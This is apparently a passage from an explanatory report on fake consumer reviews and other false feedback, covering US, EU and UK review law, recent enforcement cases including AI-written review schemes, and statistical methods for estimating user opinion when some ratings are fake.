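The main US law on fake feedback is the FTC's Consumer Review Rule (16 CFR Part 465), which took effect on 21 October 2024. It governs reviews and testimonials, meaning advertisements that present a customer's experience. The rule never mentions artificial intelligence, and it mentions bots only in a part about fake followers and views. It targets fabricated feedback regardless of who or what wrote it, because the test is whether a review is true.

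### What counts as fake

The rule's text, which accompanies the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), forbids businesses to write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents any of these:

- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used the product
- what happened when they did

A star rating with no text counts as a review, so a company that uses a script to give its chatbot five stars breaks the rule.

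According to FTC staff, the ban on reviews that describe false experiences doesn't apply to someone who claims to like a product but doesn't. If the maker paid for the praise, though, a separate ban applies, which forbids businesses from offering a reward on condition that a review is positive or negative. This covers Amazon sellers who refund buyers in exchange for five-star reviews, even if the buyer loved the product and the review discloses the refund.

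Ordinary consumers aren't liable for what they write. A business that buys a fake review is liable only if it knew or should have known that the review was false. Reviews that appear too soon after a purchase or describe the wrong product should make the business suspicious. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 for each knowing violation.

The rule also limits how a company can use a detector. A company may not imply that its website shows most or all of its reviews while hiding the bad ones. It may withhold reviews that it reasonably believes are fake, but it must apply the same test to praise and criticism. A company that ran an AI-text detector only on its one-star reviews would probably not meet that condition.

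The rule doesn't prohibit paying customers to delete bad reviews, which Digital Forensics Corporation allegedly did. FTC staff warn that the practice may still break the FTC Act, the older law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Misled shoppers and honest competitors can't sue under the rule themselves.

The FTC also dropped a proposed ban on reusing one product's reviews for a "substantially different" product. Some people had asked how the ban would apply to updated products, according to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). AI companies often replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so a buyer may be reading honest reviews of a model the product no longer uses.

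### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 the FTC had accused only one company of breaking the rule, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That month it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. At least three more cases followed in 2026.

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged about reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
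| Growth Cave (business opportunities) | 2025 | Testimonials from people who hid that they worked for the company | Settlement banning the defendants from selling business opportunities |
| TruHeight (supplements for children's height) | 2026 | Several thousand five-star reviews by employees, and comments from bots | $750,000 payment |
| Premium Home Service (home repairs) | 2026 | Invented five-star reviews, which diluted real one-star reviews | Lawsuit seeking civil penalties |
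| Shein (clothing) | 2026 | Hiding or deleting critical reviews | $100 million settlement, subject to a judge's approval |

Shein's settlement also covers late deliveries and false claims about where its cotton came from (China Money Network, *Shein to Pay $100 Million to Settle US FTC Claims*, 2026). The company told the Associated Press that settling was not an admission of liability (D'Innocenzio, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, 2026).

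None of these cases was based on reviews written by a language model. In the closest one, the FTC alleged that bots posing as real people posted software-generated comments on TruHeight's Facebook and Instagram pages, while employees wrote the fake reviews on its website.

TruHeight's payment was small for the number of fakes. The company and its two founders agreed to a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will suspend the rest once they pay $750,000, because they can't afford the full amount. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, the payment comes to $250 each, and it also settles claims about false health advertising. A seller who saw a 1% chance of having to pay $250 per fake would treat the risk as an extra cost of $2.50 per review. If a court counted each review as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be over 200 times what TruHeight has to pay.

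### Can a writing tool be to blame?

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that included a tool for generating customer reviews. In September 2024, shortly before the rule took effect, the FTC accused the company of breaking the FTC Act. According to DLA Piper, the FTC said the tool added important details unrelated to anything the user had typed, so users who posted the results would be posting false reviews. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. But the FTC didn't allege that anyone had posted a review from Rytr.

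The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, which can break the law even if the supplier deceives nobody. It also called the service unfair because it was likely to harm consumers and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two in December 2024.

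Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, argued that the same reasoning would condemn companies that make pencils, printers and smartphones, since people can use them to write false advertisements too. Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 he and the only other remaining commissioner cancelled the settlement.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains why the commissioners set aside the settlement with Rytr. A supplier can be liable if it provides the deceptive material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr established none of these. Customers could use the tool honestly by treating its output as a first draft and editing it, and nobody had shown that its reviews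 had harmed anyone. The commissioners also decided that the settlement unduly burdened AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review past orders for such burdens, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the agency's first action under the plan.

The comparison with pencils isn't very convincing, because a pencil doesn't invent details such as movers arriving on time. It is also hard to imagine an honest reason for one person to generate 83,000 reviews of moving services. But the commissioners' point about evidence is strong, because anyone who brings a case about deceiving shoppers should show that some shoppers could have seen the reviews.

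No court ruled on either argument, and a company that knows its customers are posting fakes could still be liable. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a shift from policing tools to policing people who publish fakes. The newer Consumer Review Rule probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because it defines a review as something that appears on a website, which excludes text that stays in a writing tool.

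The FTC's commissioners did agree unanimously on a case against Sitejabber, a review platform. The FTC alleged that Sitejabber gave businesses ratings from customers who hadn't yet received their orders, which let those businesses pass them off as product ratings. Sitejabber supplied the misleading ratings itself, whereas Rytr's customers decided what to do with the text it generated.

### A seller who posted the reviews too

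In September 2026 Singapore's competition and consumer watchdog announced action against Julian Tung Yan Kai, who allegedly sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), Tung used a language model to write the reviews and recruited people through Telegram to post them. He has admitted generating fake reviews and paying people to post them, and 45 businesses have admitted buying from him. The case is much more direct evidence that AI-written fakes reach real review sites than a dip in average ratings after a model's release.

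Tung's methods resembled those in Meng and colleagues' experiment. He varied the writing style, added local details and included small imperfections. Some reviews described initial doubts before turning positive. His online dashboard generated new reviews from a client's genuine four-star and five-star Google reviews, and the client could edit the new ones before they were posted.

Packages cost $139 to $219, so the service apparently wasn't cheap even though the text was. Tung still needed people with accounts, and he told them not to post duplicates. He also promised to replace reviews that platforms removed, up to 30% of the number purchased, so he evidently expected some to be caught.

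The 45 businesses must find and remove their fake reviews and display an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. Tung must stop selling reviews and publish an apology too. The measures AsiaOne describes do not include fines. Two other businesses refused the watchdog's terms and remain under investigation, and a second phase will cover the rest of Tung's clients.

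Under the US rule, Tung would be easier to pursue than Rytr because he arranged for people to publish the reviews. His clients could be liable for buying them.

### What must a review site check?

The US rule does not require websites that merely display other people's reviews to look for fakes, even if the sites ask customers for reviews and calculate an average rating.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has had specific rules on reviews since May 2022. A business may not submit false reviews or pay someone else to do so. If it tells shoppers that its reviews come from people who bought or used the product, it must take reasonable and proportionate steps to check. A business that gives access to reviews must also explain whether and how it checks that they come from real customers, so it can choose not to check if it says so. Italy fined Trustpilot over this kind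 of problem with its "verified" label.

The United Kingdom goes further by requiring anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, whatever they tell shoppers. This duty comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025. The Act defines a fake review as one presented as reflecting a person's genuine experience when it doesn't. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025, Google and Amazon promised the authority to do more about fake reviews, though those promises ended an investigation begun under an older law.

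The Act also forbids offering services that help businesses post fake reviews. A tool like Rytr's might therefore face more legal risk in Britain than in the United States, at least if its maker marketed it for writing reviews of experiences nobody had.

### Which kinds of feedback do these laws cover?

| Feedback | Do review laws apply? | What else might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Fake five-star review of a chatbot | Yes, in the US, UK and EU | General laws against deception |
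| Genuine review that AI has polished | Not if the experience is true | The website's own rules |
| Rigged leaderboard vote | Unclear | Laws on false advertising or market manipulation |
| Bot's survey answer | Probably not | The survey panel's contract; fraud law |
| False preference label | Probably not | The annotator's contract; fraud law |

(The entries for votes, surveys and labels are inferences from the wording of the laws.)

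The UK and EU rules protect consumers, so they may not cover a fake review that only companies will read. A fake review of a guardrail sold to banks, for example, would probably fall under separate laws on misleading advertising between businesses.

The US rule doesn't make a customer liable if a chatbot adds something untrue while polishing their review. A website that drafts reviews for customers to approve, as G2 was testing, might lose the exemption for review hosts because it does more than display reviews.

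Arena votes are a borderline case under the US rule, which defines a review as a consumer's evaluation of a product, published on a website that collects and displays such evaluations. A vote is an evaluation, but Arena's leaderboard displays scores calculated from the votes instead of each vote. If votes do count as reviews, the rule would forbid an AI lab from using bots to vote or paying people to vote for its model. A lab that advertised a rank it had rigged could also face a case under the FTC Act, as Workado did over its accuracy claim. Someone who rigged the vote to win a bet on Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, might break laws against market manipulation.

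Survey answers, like public comments to government agencies, aren't product reviews. Someone who uses an AI agent to pose as a person and collect survey fees is probably breaking the panel's terms and may be committing fraud. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New Hampshire charged eight people over an alleged scheme to sell about $10 million of fraudulent survey data, but prosecutors are unlikely to pursue one person for a $1.50 fee.

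The rules for preference labels come mostly from contracts, as with Mercor's ban on using language models. A supplier that knowingly sold a model's choices as human judgments could also face a fraud claim, which the buyer would have to prove.

False thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot's answers are even harder to fit into these laws. The US rule bans buying or selling fake "indicators of social media influence", such as likes and followers. That might include GitHub stars, which are public. But the FTC deliberately left out engagement figures that the public can't see, and usually only the developer sees a chatbot's thumbs-up clicks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to guard against tampering with their training data, where appropriate, but it doesn't ban anyone from submitting false clicks.

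## How can a developer or regulator measure opinion when some feedback is false?

A developer can estimate what users think without identifying every fake response. Text detectors and account checks reduce the share of fake feedback, but nobody knows exactly how much they miss. Asking a small random sample of confirmed users of the product is often easier.

### Why 150 ratings can be as good as a million

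In a very large body of open feedback, which anyone can submit, almost all the error is bias. A random sample of m verified ratings has no bias if everyone in it answers, so its average squared error is σ²/m, where σ is the standard deviation. The two are equally accurate when

σ²/m = bias², or m = σ²/bias²

Version B of the writing assistant has a bias of 0.12 stars. With the standard deviation that Lerman and colleagues found on Trustpilot, m is 2.16/0.0144, or about 150 verified ratings, however many open ratings there are. The number depends heavily on the bias. It takes 24 verified ratings to match an open average that is off by 0.3 stars, but about 5,400 to match one that is off by 0.02.

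*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* compared COVID-19 surveys with official vaccination figures. A survey on Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, but in the spring of 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been. A polling company's panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by postal address, tracked the official figures well.

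An estimate that is only as accurate as the polluted average may not be accurate enough to compare two versions. With 150 ratings, the standard error is 0.12 stars, which is larger than version A's true lead over B of 0.1 stars. The developer would need about 3,400 verified ratings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level.

### People who agree to be verified

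Verified users may also differ from everyone else. If a share r of the people the developer contacts agree to take part, the verified average is off by

(1 − r) × (average of those who agree − average of those who refuse)

If 30% agree, and they would rate the product 0.2 stars higher than the rest would, the error is 0.14 stars, which is more than the fake feedback added to B's rating.

Such differences can be large. On Trustpilot, verified reviews average one star higher than unverified ones. Lerman and colleagues suggest that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous and that companies may encourage happy customers to leave verified reviews. Treating the verified average as the true one would mean attributing the whole gap to fake reviews.

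Developers can reduce this problem by choosing people at random from their customer list instead of waiting for volunteers, and following up with those who don't reply. *Conducting Research Surveys via E-Mail and the Web*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, describes a small 1995 experiment in which advance notice and reminders raised the response to an email survey from 40% to 63%. A developer also has data on the people who never reply, such as how often they use the product and whether they renewed. If heavy users are overrepresented among those who answered, the developer can give their answers less weight.

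### Combining the two samples

Using 150 verified ratings to correct the average of 100,000 open ratings gives a developer no better an estimate than the verified ratings alone. Suppose the open ratings average 3.92 and the verified ratings average 3.83. The estimated bias is 0.09, and subtracting it from 3.92 gives 3.83, the verified average again. The RAND guide shows that this always happens. However many open ratings there are, the correction contains all the random error of the verified sample.

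Subtraction does help when the same people have given both kinds of rating. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method of this kind for combining a cheap, possibly biased measurement of many things with an accurate measurement of a few. For ratings, it amounts to

corrected average = open average − (checked users' open average − checked users' verified average)

Suppose the scripts that gave version B five stars were run by real users who wanted to collect the reward. The developer phones 400 of the 100,000 raters, chosen at random. Their open ratings of B averaged 3.95, but their phone ratings average 3.84. Subtracting this difference from the average open rating of all 100,000 raters gives a corrected average of 3.92 − (3.95 − 3.84) = 3.81.

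If honest users give the same rating on the phone as they did before, combining the 400 calls with the open ratings gives a standard error of about 0.03 stars. The calls alone would have a standard error of 0.07, and the developer would need 2,500 of them to reach 0.03. In practice people change their minds, and if honest users' second ratings typically differ from their first by 0.7 stars, the combined estimate is about as precise as 1,100 calls alone.

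The open ratings can be badly biased without biasing the result. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that when the cheap measure is poor, the method is less efficient but still valid. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that can put less weight on the cheap measure. With a suitable weight, this version is never less precise than using the accurate measurements alone.

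The method works only if the developer knows each person's chance of selection, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out for this whole family of corrections. People must also answer the phone and tell the truth. An account with nobody behind it can't answer, and the developer can't distinguish it from a customer who is too busy to answer. If many of the fake ratings come from such accounts, the developer should start with a list of paying customers and ignore ratings from anyone else.

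### Borrowing the correction from somewhere else

When different people answered the two surveys, the estimate of the bias has to come from other data. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (Sen and Lahiri, 2024) tests this approach on six American surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2021, each with about 5,000 respondents. Three used opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, and three used panels that recruit by postal address. All six asked the same questions, and government statistics supplied the right answers to 12 of the questions.

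Many respondents in the opt-in surveys said yes to almost anything. Among adults under 30 and Hispanic adults, between 6% and 11% claimed to have received at least three of four government benefits, when the true figure was about 0.1%. Sen and Lahiri first tried reweighting the opt-in samples to look more like the population, but this didn't make them more accurate. Weighting can correct for having too few pensioners in a sample, but not for false answers.

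They then used two opt-in surveys and two address-based surveys to estimate the bias for each question and age group. They subtracted this bias from the third opt-in survey and averaged the result with the third address-based survey, giving more weight to whichever was more precise.

| Respondents in the address-based survey | Average error, that survey alone | Average error, combined |
|---|---|---|
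| 4,912 | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 4.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 8.1 points | 4.7 points |

The opt-in survey therefore helped when the clean sample was small, but made almost no difference when it was large. The test suited the method, though, because all three opt-in surveys ran in the same month and had similar problems. Fake reviews, by contrast, usually target particular products. Even if every product had the same share of fakes, the bias, ε(μs − μh), would vary with the product's honest average. If a tenth of the ratings are five-star fakes, they add 0.15 stars to a product with an honest average of 3.5 but only 0.05 to one with an average of 4.5.

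A developer could also skip the correction and mix some of the polluted ratings in with the clean ones. The RAND guide shows that, even in the best possible mixture, the polluted ratings are equivalent to at most σ²/bias² extra clean ones. For version B that is 150 again, so a developer with 1,000 verified ratings and unlimited open ones has the equivalent of 1,150 verified ratings. Finding the best mixture also requires knowing the bias. Elliott and Haviland (2007), in *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample*, concluded that mixing is worthwhile only if the bias is at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and that estimating the bias well enough takes between 1,000 and 10,000 clean responses. Few developers with that many verified ratings would need to add open ones.

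### Medians and trimmed means

A developer without a verified sample can at least choose a summary statistic that fake ratings can't easily move. The best-known example is the median, the middle rating when all ratings are sorted. If fewer than half the ratings are fake, they can't push the median outside the range of honest ratings. Another is the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest.

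The median and the trimmed mean both work well when honest values are close together. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested them on hospitals that train a shared model by averaging their updates. Both methods withstood fake hospitals when the fakes were a minority, but failed when there were ten fakes, about as many as the real hospitals.

Star ratings are widely spread. Of the Trustpilot reviews that Lerman and colleagues collected, 71.5% gave five stars and 15.1% gave one. In the table, those reviews count as honest, and added one-star fakes make up a tenth of the total.

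| Summary | Without fakes | With 10% one-star fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.18 | 3.86 |
| Mean after trimming 10% from each end | 4.48 | 4.08 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |

Trimming the highest and lowest ratings makes the average more sensitive to fakes. Many real customers also gave one star, so the fakes aren't outliers, and they lower the trimmed mean by 0.40 stars, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary mean. Trimming also raises the average by 0.3 stars even when there are no fakes. Trimming a fifth of the ratings from each end would remove every customer who gave one or two stars and produce an average of 4.84.

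The median rating stays at five stars until one-star fakes reach about 30% of all ratings. But it would also be five if 49% of honest customers had given one star, so a developer that relied on the median could overlook nearly half its users.

### Limits on influence

Sites can instead limit how much each account counts. The simplest limit is one rating per account, but it doesn't stop someone with many accounts. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proposes a more ambitious scheme in which accounts earn their influence. When someone's rating changes the site's prediction of how much a customer will like a product, the site can use the customer's own later rating to check whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Raters who improve predictions gain influence, and everyone else keeps only a tiny starting allowance. A site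 that expects 1,000 fake accounts can set the allowance low enough to limit their combined damage to a fixed amount.

Honest newcomers get the same tiny allowance, so the site ignores much of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that some of this loss is unavoidable, and that no useful system can withstand unlimited fake accounts, because doing so would mean ignoring everybody. The scheme also needs a trustworthy rating to arrive later. A web filter may never get that rating, because the parent doesn't find out what the filter missed.

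Other systems assess raters by how often they agree with the eventual consensus. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, publishes a note if enough people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. It ignores raters who match the outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, they shifted the consensus so much that the filter failed to exclude them, and the algorithm published no helpful notes.

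In simulations, coordinated raters who attacked only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of all raters to block every such note, or as little as 5% when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political leaning. Notes on the other side were unaffected, so many users would not have noticed the attack. The real site may have other defences. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested methods for combining crowd workers' labels. Weighted voting did worse than a simple majority once about 30% of workers were saboteurs, while more sophisticated statistical methods stayed accurate up to about 35%.

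Like peer prediction, any such scheme can penalise honest people with unusual opinions. If a voice assistant works well for most users but can't understand the few with uncommon accents, those few will keep disagreeing with the consensus and may lose their influence when the developer most needs their feedback.

### When fakes might be the majority

A developer can get useful ratings even when most raters are dishonest by personally rating a few items. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) assumes that reliable raters roughly agree with one another. If at least a fifth of raters are reliable, they form one large group, and there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The developer keeps the group that agrees best with their own ratings. Without those ratings, the task is impossible when fewer than half of raters are reliable, because dishonest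 raters can imitate a group of honest people with different tastes.

The number of items the developer must rate doesn't grow with the size of the collection, so this method is practical for questions such as whether an answer is correct. On questions of taste, the developer's own preferences would decide who counts as reliable. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* avoids this problem with a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. But its method helps each user decide whom to deal with, while a developer choosing which version to release needs one answer for everyone.

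For a choice between two versions, a developer can also keep the current one unless the new one wins by a wide margin. If a share ε of the votes is fake, the new version has the support of most real voters whenever its share of all votes exceeds

(1 + ε)/2

With 10% fakes, the threshold for adopting a change is 55% of all votes. With one-third fakes, it reaches two-thirds, which is every real vote, so beyond that point fakes can block any change. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit of one-third for voting rules of this kind. The higher threshold makes it harder for real users to get a change they want. With 20% fakes, all against the new version, three-quarters of the real voters would have to support it.

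### Is there a person behind the answer?

These methods all work better if each rating comes from a different real person. Proof of purchase or use is the cheapest check, and a developer may already have it in its usage records. Requiring this proof helped on Expedia but does little against Amazon sellers who refund their reviewers. It also excludes people who use an employer's account. Because it ties a complaint to a customer's name, it may discourage someone from reporting that a chatbot gave bad advice about an illness.

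Survey panels can follow the same person for years, which makes contradictions easier to spot. Their accuracy seems to depend heavily on how they recruit. In the Pew data that Sen and Lahiri used, average errors were 6.1 to 8.7 percentage points in the opt-in panels and 2.4 to 3.9 in the address-based ones. The two kinds were about equally accurate among people over 65, but the opt-in errors were 12 to 16 points among those under 30, so a cheap opt-in panel is a bigger risk for a company with young users.

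Address-based panels are slow to build, and only 3% to 7% of the people originally selected took part, after counting everyone who declined to join, dropped out or skipped the survey. The panels' good results suggest that a low response rate matters less than who is able to volunteer, though people who refuse all surveys might have distinctive views about AI. Panel accounts can also be sold, as the Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts show.

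In-person interviews are the hardest kind for software to answer, so Zhang and colleagues used supervised people as their comparison group. Interviewers cost far more than a web form, and people may be politer about a product to someone's face. Phone calls cost less than in-person interviews and reach people who live far away, but they miss people who don't answer calls from unknown numbers.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

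In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell who is real online. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The person can then prove to a website that they hold one without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes how this can work with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For ratings, the system would also have to show that the person hasn't already voted, which requires the issuer to give each person only one credential.

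The issuer still has to establish that each applicant is unique. One approach is to scan the iris, the coloured part of the eye. That may exclude people who can't be scanned or don't want to be, and nobody can replace an iris if the data leaks. Issuers that rely on official documents would exclude people who have none.

A credential would make it expensive to run 1,000 fake accounts, because somebody would have to find 1,000 people. It wouldn't stop those people from renting out their credentials or letting an AI agent answer for them. The members of the Facebook groups that traded Amazon reviews could presumably all have passed such a check. Credentials limit how many times one person can speak, and they can't show whether the person means it. (Some of the proposal's authors worked for companies with a stake in the idea, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the identity company SpruceID.)

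### Which evidence for which decision?

| Question | Best evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What might be wrong with the product? | Open feedback | Staff can check each report, and one true report is enough |
| Which of two similar versions do users prefer? | Verified random sample | A small bias can reverse the order |
| What share of users had a common problem? | Verified random sample | Open feedback overrepresents people with a reason to write |
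| Do the people affected support a proposed rule? | Verified random sample | Campaigns can inflate either side's total |
| How much harmful material does a filter miss? | Direct test | Users don't see what it missed |
| Is an advertised accuracy rate true? | Direct test | Satisfied customers may never have checked |

Open ratings can still settle a comparison if the gap is large. Suppose product A averages 4.2 stars and product B 3.4. If they are equally good, then half of A's ratings are five-star fakes, a quarter of B's are one-star fakes, or both products have smaller shares of fakes. A buyer who thinks that implausible can choose A without a survey. The same calculation for the two versions of the writing assistant gives a share of under 2%, so their ranking is too easy to reverse for anyone to rely on it.

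When a regulator needs a verified sample, it should choose the customers itself. A company that picks which customers to survey can leave out the unhappy ones, which biases the results even if every answer is genuine. The regulator should also choose the questions for direct tests, because a company that knows them in advance can prepare.

Verified samples often miss rare harms. If a chatbot has seriously harmed one user in 100, a random sample of 150 users has about a 22% chance of missing all of those harmed. If it has harmed one in 10,000, the developer would have to survey about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of reaching even one. For rare harms, open complaints are the better place to start, even if many are false, because the developer can use a single report to decide which conversations to look up and what to test.
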